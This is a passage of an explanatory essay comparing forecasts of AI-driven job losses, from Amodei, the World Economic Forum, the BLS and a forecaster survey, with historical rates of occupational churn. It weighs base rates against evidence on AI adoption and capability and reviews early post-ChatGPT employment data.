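The AI losses alone would exceed the Economic Policy Institute's peak of 26.8 points, in the 1940s, if entry-level white-collar jobs made up more than 13.4 percent of employment. If ordinary occupational change continued at the rate of the 2000s and the AI losses added to it in full, a share of about 7 percent would be enough. The forecast could imply slower change than in any recent decade or faster change than in any decade on record, depending on the share of jobs that are entry-level and white-collar, which nobody has measured well.

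The length of the period matters just as much. If the change took one year instead of five, the 10 percent assumption would give 10 points of churn in that year, nearly four times the average annual pace of the 1940s.

The forecast looks more extreme when measured by outright job losses than by churn. Under the 10 percent assumption, Amodei's forecast means losing 5 percent of jobs in five years, or 10 percent per decade. That is a little above the peak of almost 9 percent that ITIF found for the 1940s, although the forecast implies less churn than that decade had. This comparison assumes that employers don't offset some of the losses by adding senior jobs in the same occupations.

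Small changes in a forecast's wording can also change the result. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a policy brief from Stanford University's SIEPR, describes Amodei's prediction as the loss of half of white-collar jobs, leaving out "entry-level." Management, professional and office occupations employ 53.7 percent of workers. If half of those jobs were lost and everyone found work elsewhere, the result would be about 54 points of churn in five years, twice the figure for the whole of the 1940s.

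The two parts of Amodei's warning can be checked against each other. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026). If 5 percent of employed people lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise to about 9 percent, just below his range. Reaching 20 percent would require the loss of about 16.5 percent of all jobs. Half of entry-level white-collar jobs would equal that loss only if such jobs made up 33 percent of employment, or about three-fifths of all white-collar work. The upper end of his unemployment forecast therefore implies losses well beyond entry-level office jobs, perhaps through a wider recession.

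Amodei's later statements, as Lichtenberg reports them, do not make his forecast more specific. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans" that could leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. In May he suggested that automation might mostly multiply what each worker produces, and in June he said that large, lasting job losses might be inherent in the technology. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a more specific forecast that July, saying he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

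### Jobs created and displaced worldwide

The World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025* forecasts that 170 million jobs will appear and 92 million will disappear by 2030, and describes this as disruption equal to 22 percent of jobs. It equates the new jobs to 14 percent of current employment, which implies a total of about 1.21 billion jobs. The displaced jobs are then 7.6 percent of the total, and the two percentages add up to 22 percent after rounding.

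That figure isn't churn, because total employment would grow by 78 million, or 6.4 percent. An occupation that grew 3 percent would count as a source of new jobs even though its share of employment fell. Calculating the share changes requires the starting sizes of the growing and shrinking occupations. Without those sizes, we can still calculate limits if we assume that each occupation only gains jobs or only loses them.

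- Churn is lowest if the shrinking occupations employ exactly 92 million people and vanish completely. They lose 7.6 points of share, so churn is about 15 points.
- Churn is highest if all 170 million new jobs are in occupations that did not exist before. These would make up 13.2 percent of employment in 2030, so churn is about 26 points.

The World Economic Forum's five-year forecast works out to about 30 to 53 points per decade, faster than any decade in the Economic Policy Institute's American series. This does not mean that the Forum expects AI to cause record disruption, because the forecast covers many causes and the whole world, for which the American record is not a base rate. The Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2025) identifies technology as the largest cause, but the green transition and changes in population also create jobs, and economic uncertainty displaces them.

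The lower limit also depends on the assumption about occupations. If companies in one country hire accountants while companies in another lay them off, the gains and losses partly cancel in the occupation's total, and churn could be below 15 points. The forecast draws on a survey of more than 1,000 companies that employ over 14 million people, equal to a little more than 1 percent of the jobs the forecast covers.

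### The official American projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), released in August 2026, projects the size of every occupational group, so converting it requires no assumption about where displaced workers go. Total employment would grow 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million jobs in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, compared with 10.9 percent over the previous ten years. Healthcare support would grow fastest, at 13.3 percent, while office and administrative support would lose 752,100 jobs, or 4 percent.

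The previous edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment by major occupational group* table gives figures for all 22 groups in 2024 and 2034. For example, office and administrative support falls from 11.4 to 10.6 percent of jobs, and healthcare support rises from 4.7 to 5.1 percent. Adding up the changes for all the groups gives churn of 3.3 points. The new edition probably implies about the same churn, because office, sales and production occupations together lose about 1.4 points of share in both editions, if sales and production started at roughly the same size in each.

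This is far below anything in the historical record. The Cleveland Fed's broad groups, which are the closest match, had churn of 8.6 points from 2005 to 2015, a calm period. Much of the difference comes from how the Bureau makes its projections. It assumes full employment in the final year and technological progress in line with the past, and it adjusts for new technologies only where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. Projections also leave out the unexpected booms and slumps in particular occupations that add to churn in any real decade.

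The low figure is therefore poor evidence that AI will change employment slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. Assuming higher productivity equally in every industry would raise projected output but leave projected employment the same. To project a different mix of jobs, the Bureau would have to know which industries would gain most from AI, and it has no data on that.

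The projections for single occupations are also moderate by past standards. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports projected declines by 2035 of nearly 28 percent for telephone operators and 26 percent for data-entry keyers, or about 3.2 and 3 percent a year. By ITIF's figures, both occupations shrank faster from 2000 to 2015, at 5.5 and 3.5 percent a year. The largest projected decline TechInformed lists is 34 percent, or about 4 percent a year, for word processors and typists.

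### Why exposure is not displacement

AI exposure is an estimate of the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a ranking of occupations by exposure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), along with the new projections. According to TechInformed, the ranking combines five outside sources. Three compare AI's abilities with occupations' tasks or required abilities, and two record what people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for. The Bureau sorts occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure, and puts 206 in the highest.

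These categories can't be converted into churn. They rank occupations against each other, so there would be a top category even if AI could do very little. They also don't separate tasks that AI takes over from tasks it helps people do. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top category, but the Bureau projects that by 2035 the number of customer service representatives will fall by 5 percent and the number of web developers will grow by nearly 4 percent.

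As in Bessen's weaving example, the effect on employment depends on sales as well as on the labor saved. If AI removes a fraction x of the labor in each unit of output, and output grows to q times its former level, employment changes by a factor of

E = (1 − x) × q

Amodei gave such an example in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In the formula, x is 0.9, so employment stays the same only if output grows tenfold. If output grows fivefold, half the jobs disappear. A measure of exposure can help estimate x, but it contains no information about q.

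Even a precise estimate of exposure is compatible with a wide range of job losses. Deming and colleagues cite research that found AI language models could automate at least 10 percent of the tasks of up to 80 percent of American workers. Suppose this reduced the labor needed in those workers' occupations by 10 percent. Then 8 percent of all jobs would disappear if output did not grow, but none would if output grew by 11 percent.

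### A survey with probabilities

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, AI specialists and skilled forecasters what would happen to the American economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can outperform all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers by 2030, and can do the work as cheaply and reliably as people. The scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely employers use it. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance and the moderate one 47 percent.

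Forecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute study predicted the labor force participation rate, the percentage of adults who have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast is that the rate will fall from 62.6 percent in 2025 to 59.1 percent in 2030 and 55 percent in 2050. The study's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, gives an 80 percent range for 2050 of 45.5 to 61 percent.

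Only part of this fall is due to AI. According to HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force*, the economists expected participation to fall to 59.2 percent by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly. In the rapid scenario, they attributed about half the decline, or around 10 million lost jobs, to AI.

These forecasts don't specify how many jobs each occupation would lose, so they give only a range for churn. Ten million jobs are about 6.1 percent of current employment. If every occupation lost the same percentage of its jobs, there would be no churn. If the losses eliminated some occupations and left the others untouched, churn would be about 12 points over 25 years, or 5 points per decade. AI could cause more churn by moving people between the remaining occupations, which the participation forecasts don't cover. The economists also ranked 43 occupational categories by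 expected job growth, with clerks near the bottom, but the ranking doesn't show how much any category would grow or shrink.

Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, rather than of how soon it would arrive. Evidence that AI can do more tasks would therefore resolve only part of the disagreement.

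### Forecasts of mass unemployment

Employment shares cover only people who have jobs. If every occupation lost half its workers and none of them found new work, every share would stay the same and churn would be zero. The table shows what happens when a group of occupations loses half its jobs, none of those workers finds another job, and the rest of the economy doesn't change.

| Group's share of employment (%) | All jobs lost (%) | Churn (points) |
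|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 24.7 |
| 60 | 30 | 34.3 |
| 80 | 40 | 26.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 0 |

Churn rises at first, then falls as job losses spread to more of the economy. Low churn in the past is therefore evidence against forecasts that the mix of occupations will change very quickly, but it sets no limit on future unemployment. A forecast that AI will replace people across nearly all occupations at once needs a different base rate.

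The best single series for such forecasts is the employment rate, the percentage of adults with a job. The unemployment rate leaves out people who stop looking for work. In the survey's rapid scenario, the economists expected unemployment of only 6 percent. If unemployment were 6 percent in 2030, the employment rate would fall from about 60 percent to 55.6 percent, mostly because people had left the labor force.

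The overall employment rate also falls as the population ages. Economists often avoid this problem by using the rate for people aged 25 to 54, but that excludes most of the youngest workers, who would be among the first affected if Amodei's forecast came true. Employment rates for separate age groups would work better.

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that labor force participation was last below 60 percent in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. A return to that level because AI had replaced workers would be a very different event. The Great Depression is the closest American precedent for unemployment of 10 to 20 percent lasting a year or more.

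The final table compares the forecasts with the record. The converted figures for Amodei cover only AI's effect and assume the change takes five years.

| Forecast | Churn over the period (points) | Pace per decade (points) | Nearest historical decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024–2034 | 3.3 | 3.3 | None as low; the closest is 2005–2015, at 8.6 in broad groups |
| Amodei, if entry-level white-collar jobs are 3.2% of employment | 3.2 | 6.4 | Below the 2000s (12.6) |
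| Amodei, if they are 10% | 10 | 20 | 1990s (18.6) |
| Amodei, if they are 15.5% | 15.5 | 31 | Above the 1940s (26.8) |
| World Economic Forum, worldwide and all causes, to 2030 | 15 to 26 | 30 to 53 | Above the 1940s, but the American record is a poor match |
| Karger and colleagues, jobs lost to AI by 2050 with rapid progress | 0 to 12 | 0 to 5 | Below the 2000s |
| Karger and colleagues, participation of 59.1% in 2030 with rapid progress | Not convertible | Not convertible | 1960s, by participation |
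| Amodei, unemployment of 10 to 20% | Not convertible | Not convertible | 1930s, by unemployment |

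## Deciding how much weight the historical rate deserves

On some readings, Amodei's forecast implies faster occupational change than in any decade of the Economic Policy Institute's series. The forecast could still be right, since change can exceed past rates and a forecaster may know something about AI that isn't in census figures from the 1940s. The comparison shows how unusual the coming decade would have to be, and how much that counts against the forecast depends on how well past decades represent this one.

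### Combining a base rate with evidence about AI

Suppose we want to know whether churn over the next ten years will exceed 26.8 points, the record set in the 1940s. The Economic Policy Institute's series covers seven complete decades. If the next decade were like those seven in every relevant way, each of the eight would be equally likely to have the most churn, so the chance of a new record would be one in eight, or 12.5 percent. But churn has stayed well below its peak since 1980, so 5 percent is a more sensible starting point.

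Now suppose AI may be a different kind of event, for which those seven decades are a poor guide. Let p be the chance of that, and suppose record churn would then have a 60 percent chance. The overall chance of a record is

P = 0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.60 × p

| Chance that AI is a different kind of event (%) | Chance of record churn (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 10.5 |
| 30 | 21.5 |
| 50 | 32.5 |

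The 5 and 60 percent are illustrations, but the result would depend mostly on p with any similar figures. With p at 30 percent, doubling the historical chance from 5 to 10 percent raises the result by 3.5 points. Keeping the historical chance at 5 percent and raising p from 30 to 50 percent raises it by 11 points. Two people who agree on the census figures can therefore reach estimates for the next decade that differ by a factor of three because they chose different values of p.

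Evidence should change p only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds times the ratio of those two likelihoods. If p starts at 20 percent, the odds are 1 to 4. A finding that is three times as likely if AI is a different kind of event changes the odds to 3 to 4, which makes p about 43 percent and raises the chance of record churn from 16 to 29 percent. The calm of 1990 to 2017 helps to justify the 5 percent, but it should change p little, because people who expect great changes from today's AI had no reason to expect them before it existed.

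Choosing the reference class, the set of past cases to compare AI with, is harder than calculating the rate. If the class is decades of American employment, record occupational change is rare by definition. General-purpose technologies such as electricity took decades to change the workforce, but there are only three or four of them. Popular software can reach most of its users within a few years. Where a machine took over every task in an occupation, as automatic switching did for telephone operators, employment fell sharply. AI belongs to all these classes to some degree, so the dispute is largely about which of its features matter most for jobs.

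### The case for relying on history

Atkinson and Wu, writing for ITIF, start from the record of past alarms. They call predictions that human labor will soon be redundant "likely vastly overstated, as they always have been." They add that people in every era think their own technology is accelerating. Someone in 1900 could have cited cars, electric lighting, the telephone and the record player as evidence.

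The 1960s provide a good example. President Johnson created a commission on automation in 1964, and Deming and colleagues note that it recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the widespread job losses it expected. Those losses did not happen, and the share of Americans with a job is substantially higher now than then.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because each alarm concerned a different machine. Even if a technology that could replace most human labor arrived, all the earlier alarms would still have been false. Skeptics have also made bad predictions. In a 2017 interview for Axios' *Why it's dangerous to fear the robot revolution*, Atkinson cited AI scientists who had told him that machines would not come close to general human abilities, and said AI would not be able to write a complex legal brief. AI models now draft legal briefs. That year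 he and Wu also thought the next technological wave was probably a long way off, after a lull of perhaps 20 to 25 years, but ChatGPT appeared five years later.

Deming, Ong and Summers put more weight on how long adoption takes. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, but by 1899 only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting, as Deming recounts in Forked Lightning. Factories had electrified about half their machinery by the early 1920s, some 40 years after the light bulb and 90 years after Michael Faraday discovered how to generate a current. Steam-powered factories had grouped their machines around heavy central driveshafts. Electricity let owners spread the machines along a production line, but to benefit they had to rebuild the factory and retrain its workers.

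Deming also cites the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, who studied 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted new technologies an average of about 45 years after their invention. He reasons that if the AI breakthroughs of 2014 to 2017 were as important as Edison's first power plant, adoption will continue for another four decades. But Comin and Hobijn also found that these delays have been getting shorter, so the two-century average probably overstates the delay for a technology invented now.

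Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a similar argument without playing down the technology. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they think people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, and that this will limit how quickly AI's effects arrive. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and companies found safe ways to shorten them. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the basic position a year earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet.

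The argument that retraining and regulation slow adoption is a better reason to trust the historical rate than the list of failed alarms, because it identifies a cause of slow change that could still apply. It gives little reason to expect a delay of decades where an organization can adopt AI without retraining many people or waiting for a regulator.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The best-known modern forecast is Frey and Osborne's estimate, first published in 2013, that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation within "a decade or two." A statistical model extended their judgments of 70 occupations to 702, using Labor Department ratings of requirements such as manual dexterity and social perceptiveness. The 47 percent is the share of workers in high-risk occupations, meaning those the model gave a probability of automation above 70 percent. The estimate describes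 what machines might become able to do, but many readers took it as a forecast of job losses.

Deming points out that eleven years later the United States had 22 million more jobs. This counts against predictions of mass unemployment, but it is a weak test of Frey and Osborne's forecast, because a growing economy can add jobs while machines eliminate many others. The two decades from 2013 also don't end until 2033. A fairer test is whether the occupations they considered most at risk have done worse than the rest.

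Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) tested Frey and Osborne's scores against changes in employment from 2019 to 2024 in 70 occupations. They carried out the study, *Rethinking Automation Risk*, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

| Risk according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment (%) | Occupations that shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | −3 | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | −6 | 11 |
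| Low | 16 | +8 | 8 |

The scores had some predictive value, since on average low-risk occupations grew and the others shrank. But they did little to identify which occupations would shrink. Half the low-risk occupations shrank, compared with 58 percent of the high-risk ones. The averages also weight every occupation equally, regardless of size. Modeling, a high-risk occupation, grew by 131 percent. Without it, the high-risk average would be about −6 percent, the same as for the moderate group.

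The sample is also limited because it comes from a Microsoft study's lists of the occupations where the company's Copilot assistant was most and least useful, which leave out everything in between. Over the five years, employment rose by 4 percent in the occupations where Copilot was most useful and fell by about 1 percent in those where it was least useful. Most of that period came before ChatGPT or soon after it, so these figures are a reasonable test of a 2013 forecast but a poor guide to what current AI will do.

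Michael Handel examined a broader set of claims for the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) in 2022. He collected 27 occupations, from truck drivers to lawyers, that well-known works on automation had cited as vulnerable. Between 2008 and 2018, employment in these occupations grew by 7.5 percent, slightly faster than total employment and almost exactly as fast as the BLS had projected. The projections for individual occupations had large errors in both directions, which mostly canceled out in the total.

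| Occupations, 2008–2018 | Projected change (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 | +7.8 | +7.5 |
| 10 exposed mainly to newer AI and robotics | +8.7 | +13.9 |
| 17 also exposed to older computer technology | +7.1 | +2.7 |
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2 | +49.4 |
| Ticket agents | +8.1 | −20.5 |
| Journalists | −6.3 | −28.3 |
| Computer programmers | −2.9 | −41.3 |
| Telemarketers | −11.1 | −50.9 |

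Some of these declines had a main cause other than automation. The Bureau's researchers attributed most of the fall in the number of programmers to offshoring, and most of the fall in the number of telemarketers to caller ID and "do not call" lists. A forecaster who correctly predicted what software could do would still have missed both causes.

Handel also worked out what losing 47 percent of jobs in twenty years would require. An occupation that shrinks by 25 percent per decade loses 44 percent of its jobs over two decades. Between 1999 and 2018, only 15 percent of occupations shrank that fast, and they had employed 9 percent of workers at the start. Occupations that lost more than 45 percent of their jobs over the whole period lost 4.4 million in total, or 3.8 percent of all jobs in 1999. Many people read the 47 percent figure as a prediction of job losses, and losses on that scale would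 be about twelve times as large.

The Bureau's projections assume that technology will advance at its historical pace, so their accuracy shows how well relying on history has worked. Rosenthal (1999), in *The quality of BLS projections*, concluded that fifty years of projections had captured broad trends fairly accurately but had not become more accurate over time. They often predicted the direction of a change correctly but misjudged its size. For example, analysts correctly expected industries to employ fewer typists but underestimated the decline, according to Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri in *Evaluating the 1995 BLS projections*.

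BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result for 2014 to 2024. The Bureau correctly projected growth or decline 86 percent of the time. That is only slightly better than predicting growth for all 22 major groups, which would have been right 82 percent of the time because 18 of them grew.

The evaluation also compares the projections with a simple forecast in which every occupation keeps its share of employment. For detailed occupations, the Bureau's errors in employment share added up to 19.6 points, compared with 21.1 for the simple forecast. Despite the Bureau's decades of expertise, its total error was only 7 percent smaller. The improvement was larger for the 22 major groups, where the Bureau's errors added up to 9.6 points and the simple forecast's to 11.5.

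The total error of a forecast that assumes no change in shares equals churn, the amount by which shares actually changed. Churn among the 22 groups was therefore 11.5 points from 2014 to 2024, although changes in classification may account for some of it. The Bureau's projection for 2024 to 2034 implies only 3.3 points for the same number of groups. Heppner (2025), in *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?*, finds that the Bureau's past projections understated total change in the job mix by a factor of two to three. Multiplying 3.3 points by that factor gives 7 to 10 points, close to the Cleveland Fed's 8.6 for 2005 to 2015. The largest errors involve new technology. For instance, the number of data scientists grew by 553 percent when the Bureau had projected 23 percent.

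Forecasts based on what machines could do have overstated total job losses, while those based on past trends have understated how much the mix of jobs would change. Someone who starts from the historical rate should therefore use the measured rate of past churn rather than the official projection, and allow a wide margin of error for single occupations, since some have halved in a decade when the Bureau expected a small decline.

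### How fast employers adopt AI

The main argument against expecting a delay of decades is that AI spreads as software. A farmer had to buy a tractor, and a factory owner had to rebuild around electric motors, but an office that already has computers and internet access can start using AI the same day. AI needs expensive data centers, but a few companies build them for all their customers. Broady and colleagues cite research showing that a tenth of the world's population had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, less than three years after its launch. By comparison, electric lighting took about twenty years to reach 3 percent of American homes.

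Adoption speed alone could determine whether the coming decade sets a record for occupational churn. Suppose AI eventually adds 40 points of churn. If that happened evenly over the four decades that Deming has in mind, it would add 10 points per decade, less than total churn in the 2000s. If it happened in one decade, it would be one and a half times the churn of the 1940s.

The best reply is that using a technology is different from reorganizing work around it. Many people who use ChatGPT ask it questions that have nothing to do with their jobs. Others save an hour a week, which seldom lets an employer cut a position. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1890s, but the large gains came when they changed the layout of their buildings. BLS likewise assumes a historical pace of change because employers and workers need time to figure out how to fit new technology into their business.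 Rules slow the process further. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they describe as safer than human drivers.

This reply is convincing for hospitals, courts and schools, but less so for work such as translation or customer support, where few rules apply and a customer can easily judge or replace the result. Slow change at an established company also protects its workers only while the company keeps its customers. New companies built around AI could take business from slower competitors, as online retailers did from shops.

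The weight the historical rate deserves depends on how long employers take to need fewer people for a piece of work once AI can do it cheaply and reliably. This delay is a better measure than the number of AI users. Deming and colleagues expect productivity to follow a "J curve," growing slowly while companies invest in reorganizing and then faster. If output per worker rose sharply within a few years in industries that use AI heavily, a delay of four decades would look much too long. If lightly regulated companies still needed as many people for the same output five years after capable AI became available, the historical pace would deserve more weight.

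### How many of an occupation's tasks AI can do

The rate of past change may also have been low because machines could do only a narrow range of tasks. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, model an occupation as a bundle of tasks, each done by some mixture of people and equipment. In their model, the change in employment depends on both the average exposure of the tasks and how that exposure is distributed among them.

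Machines could take over half the labor in an occupation by doing half the tasks completely and none of the others. Workers could then spend all their time on the remaining tasks and produce more, which may increase demand for them. If machines instead did half of every task, workers would have no untouched task to move to, so demand for them would be more likely to fall. Software that files an economics professor's expense reports is an example of the first pattern. Automatic telephone switching, which covered all of an operator's tasks, is an extreme case of the second.

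To test the model on American data, Liu and colleagues used an AI language model to list the tasks of each census occupation for every decade from 1850 to 2010. They counted a task as exposed when its description closely resembled the text of patents from the same period. Employment later grew more slowly in occupations with higher average exposure. Among occupations with the same average exposure, employment grew more in those where the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks. The pattern held in most periods but not from 1880 to 1920, when changing definitions of occupations made the data less reliable. To check whether technology was the cause, they isolated innovations that followed from earlier breakthroughs in other fields, such as computing advances that followed breakthroughs in information storage.

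If AI can do nearly all the tasks in an occupation, the relevant precedent is the telephone operator rather than the average worker of the past century. Frey and Osborne expected three bottlenecks to prevent this in many occupations. Machines were poor at perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, at creative work and at dealing with people. Broady and colleagues review evidence that AI has narrowed all three:

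- A single AI model controls Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot Atlas, which can recover after dropping an object without separate training for each task.
- People rated jokes by an early version of ChatGPT as at least as funny as jokes by other people.
- Several language models averaged 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, on which people averaged about 56 percent.

Programming has changed just as quickly. In 2022, Handel wrote that AI-generated code often failed or needed human corrections. Broady and colleagues report that by early 2026, companies such as Spotify had announced that most of their developers review AI-written code instead of writing their own.

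In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI's time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. Earlier general-purpose technologies also kept improving, but electric motors, for example, improved by less than tenfold a year.

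These tasks are mostly in software, however, and many have answers that a computer can check. A 50% success rate would also be too low for most jobs. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Test scores may therefore rise quickly while the open-ended parts of an occupation still need a person.

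Handel adds that occupations involve more varied tasks than their titles suggest. He cites a study in which document review, the only task rated highly open to automation, took up only about 4 percent of lawyers' billed hours. But that study predates today's language models, which can also do legal research and drafting. Having varied tasks protects an occupation only if some of them remain difficult for AI.

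Work that involves contact with other people may be protected for longer. Liu and colleagues find that interpersonal tasks had little exposure to new technology throughout the period they studied, and that this limited exposure had no clear effect on employment. A high score on a written test of emotional intelligence does not show that an AI system can calm a frightened patient.

Liu and colleagues expect AI to reverse the pattern of the twentieth century and shift demand toward occupations with lower pay, lower educational requirements and more men, but they don't predict a general collapse of employment. They expect this shift because they assume AI will mainly automate mental tasks that don't require much experience. If AI also automates mental tasks that do require much experience, their estimates will understate the change.

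The evidence now favors the view that AI is broader than earlier technologies for work done entirely on a computer, but the evidence on physical and interpersonal work is still mostly laboratory results. Further gains on short tasks would be less informative than repeated tests of whole projects, including the parts nobody can score automatically, or employment figures that separate occupations in which AI does a few tasks from those in which it does nearly all of them.

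### Whether new work will still need people

In the past, machines eliminated some work while new work appeared elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, two economists who model automation, call these the displacement and reinstatement effects. Whether workers as a group gain or lose depends on which effect is larger. The damage was also limited because the machines were specialized. A tractor could replace a farmhand, but it could not do the car factory or office job he might take next.

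AI might be able to learn new kinds of work as quickly as people can, in which case demand for that work need not create many jobs. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh explore this possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do all the work people can. They rank tasks by how much computing power each requires, so machines can do harder tasks as computing power grows. In their model, wages can keep rising if there are always enough harder tasks left for people, but collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it.

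Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In his model, the economy eventually automates all the work that growth depends on. People may still do other work, but their wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace them, and workers' share of national income approaches zero. Both models work out what would follow if AI became that capable, but neither is evidence that it will, let alone within a decade.

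Atkinson and Deming reply that people always want more, so the savings from automation will keep creating demand for other work. Deming's example is health care, which grew from 5 percent of the American economy in 1960 to more than 17 percent, even though medicine had become far more effective. This is a good answer to the claim that the amount of work is fixed. But demand for health care creates jobs only to the extent that people provide the care. If AI could read scans, answer questions and manage appointments, spending could rise without a matching rise in employment.

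A better reply is that people will want some services from other people even when a machine could provide them. Teaching young children and caring for the sick are likely examples, and as other goods become cheaper, people may spend more of their income on such work. It is hard to estimate from history how many workers these services could employ, and at what wages, because customers have rarely had to choose between a person and an equally capable machine.

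AI can harm workers without being extraordinary. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that the greatest risk comes from "so-so" technologies, such as self-checkout, which replace people without raising productivity much. These may eliminate nearly as many jobs as highly productive technologies do, but generate little of the savings and new spending that would support jobs elsewhere.

Which historical series is relevant also depends on whether new work needs people. Churn is the relevant series if displaced workers move into other occupations, and the employment rate is if they don't find jobs. The most useful evidence about whether new work needs people would come from newly created specialties. In the past, rising demand for a new specialty meant hiring more people. If output in new fields grew quickly while the number of workers barely changed, AI would be doing much of the new work. If the extra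 pay for new technical skills began to disappear within a year or two while demand for the work kept growing, that would suggest AI was learning the skills about as fast as people.

### Returning to the estimate

Record churn within ten years would probably require both fast adoption and AI that can do most of the tasks in many occupations. Someone who gives each an even chance and treats them as independent should set p at 25 percent, which makes the chance of record churn about 19 percent in the earlier formula. But the two are probably related, since AI that can do more of a job gives employers more reason to adopt it and may help them reorganize. If they always occurred together, p would be 50 percent and the chance of record churn nearly 33 percent. For someone who gives each only a 20 percent chance, the chance of record churn is 7 percent if the two are independent and 16 percent if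 they always occur together.

The historical rate deserves the most weight in forecasts for the whole economy over the next year or two, because few employers can reorganize that quickly and most occupations include work that AI can't yet do. It deserves much less in ten-year forecasts for office occupations, where AI already does many of the tasks and employers need little new equipment to use it.

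## Checking whether change since 2022 has left the historical range

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so economists now have about four years of data to compare with the historical record. Across the whole workforce, the job mix has changed only slightly faster than in comparable earlier periods. In the occupations most exposed to AI, however, employment of workers in their early twenties has fallen well behind that of their peers. Both findings can be true because those young workers make up a small part of the workforce.

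### Setting up the comparison

Researchers who monitor the job mix usually choose November 2022 as their start date, although few employers used AI heavily then. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, suggest that 2026 may be the first year in which workplaces used AI widely enough to affect new graduates measurably. If the start date is too early, years with little change dilute a recent shift. If researchers choose a later date, they may be tempted to look at the data first and pick the month from which change looks fastest. They can guard against both problems by fixing the date in advance and also reporting results from a second date.

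The intervals should be equally long, because change looks faster over short windows. But AI needed less new equipment than the internet did, so it had probably spread further after the same number of months. If so, an equal amount of occupational change would suggest that AI has a weaker effect than the internet for a given amount of use.

Survey noise matters most in the monthly Current Population Survey, which has the earliest data but can show several points of churn even when nothing has changed. Comparing two periods measured the same way removes much of this error if the samples are about the same size.

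It also helps to extend the series back several years and see whether its slope changed when the technology arrived, because a series that was already rising before 2022 is weak evidence about AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 national indicators of explosive growth driven by AI, and in May 2026 the lab rated two of them as strong evidence. One was capital's share of income, which the lab also describes as continuing a long-running upward trend.

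### The job mix since ChatGPT

Gimbel, Kinder, Kendall and Lee made this comparison in 2025 for the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, and describe it in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*. They measured how much the occupational mix changed in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and compared that with similar periods after the introduction of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster after ChatGPT's release, but the change had already sped up before then.

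Stan Ventures, a marketing company, reports that the study's dissimilarity index moved about 7 points between 1996 and 2002 and has run about one point higher in the AI period.

A one-point gap matters more than it sounds because it equals 2 points of churn. In the Economic Policy Institute's series, churn averaged 2.7 points a year in the 1940s, 1.9 in the 1990s and 1.3 in the 2000s. Over 33 months, the 1940s pace would produce about 2 to 4 points more churn than the pace of the internet years. If the gap is real, the job mix may have been changing nearly as fast as in the 1940s, the record decade.

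There are good reasons to doubt that it is. The two series use different lists of occupations, and noise could produce a gap of this size. For example, if the recent samples were a fifth smaller than the earlier ones, noise would rise by about 12 percent, or as much as 1 point of churn, half the gap. The early start also fits the high churn that Deming and colleagues found in a window ending in 2022, before AI could have had much effect.

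If AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations should fall, and people from those occupations should make up more of the unemployed. Gimbel and her coauthors also checked for these two changes and found neither.

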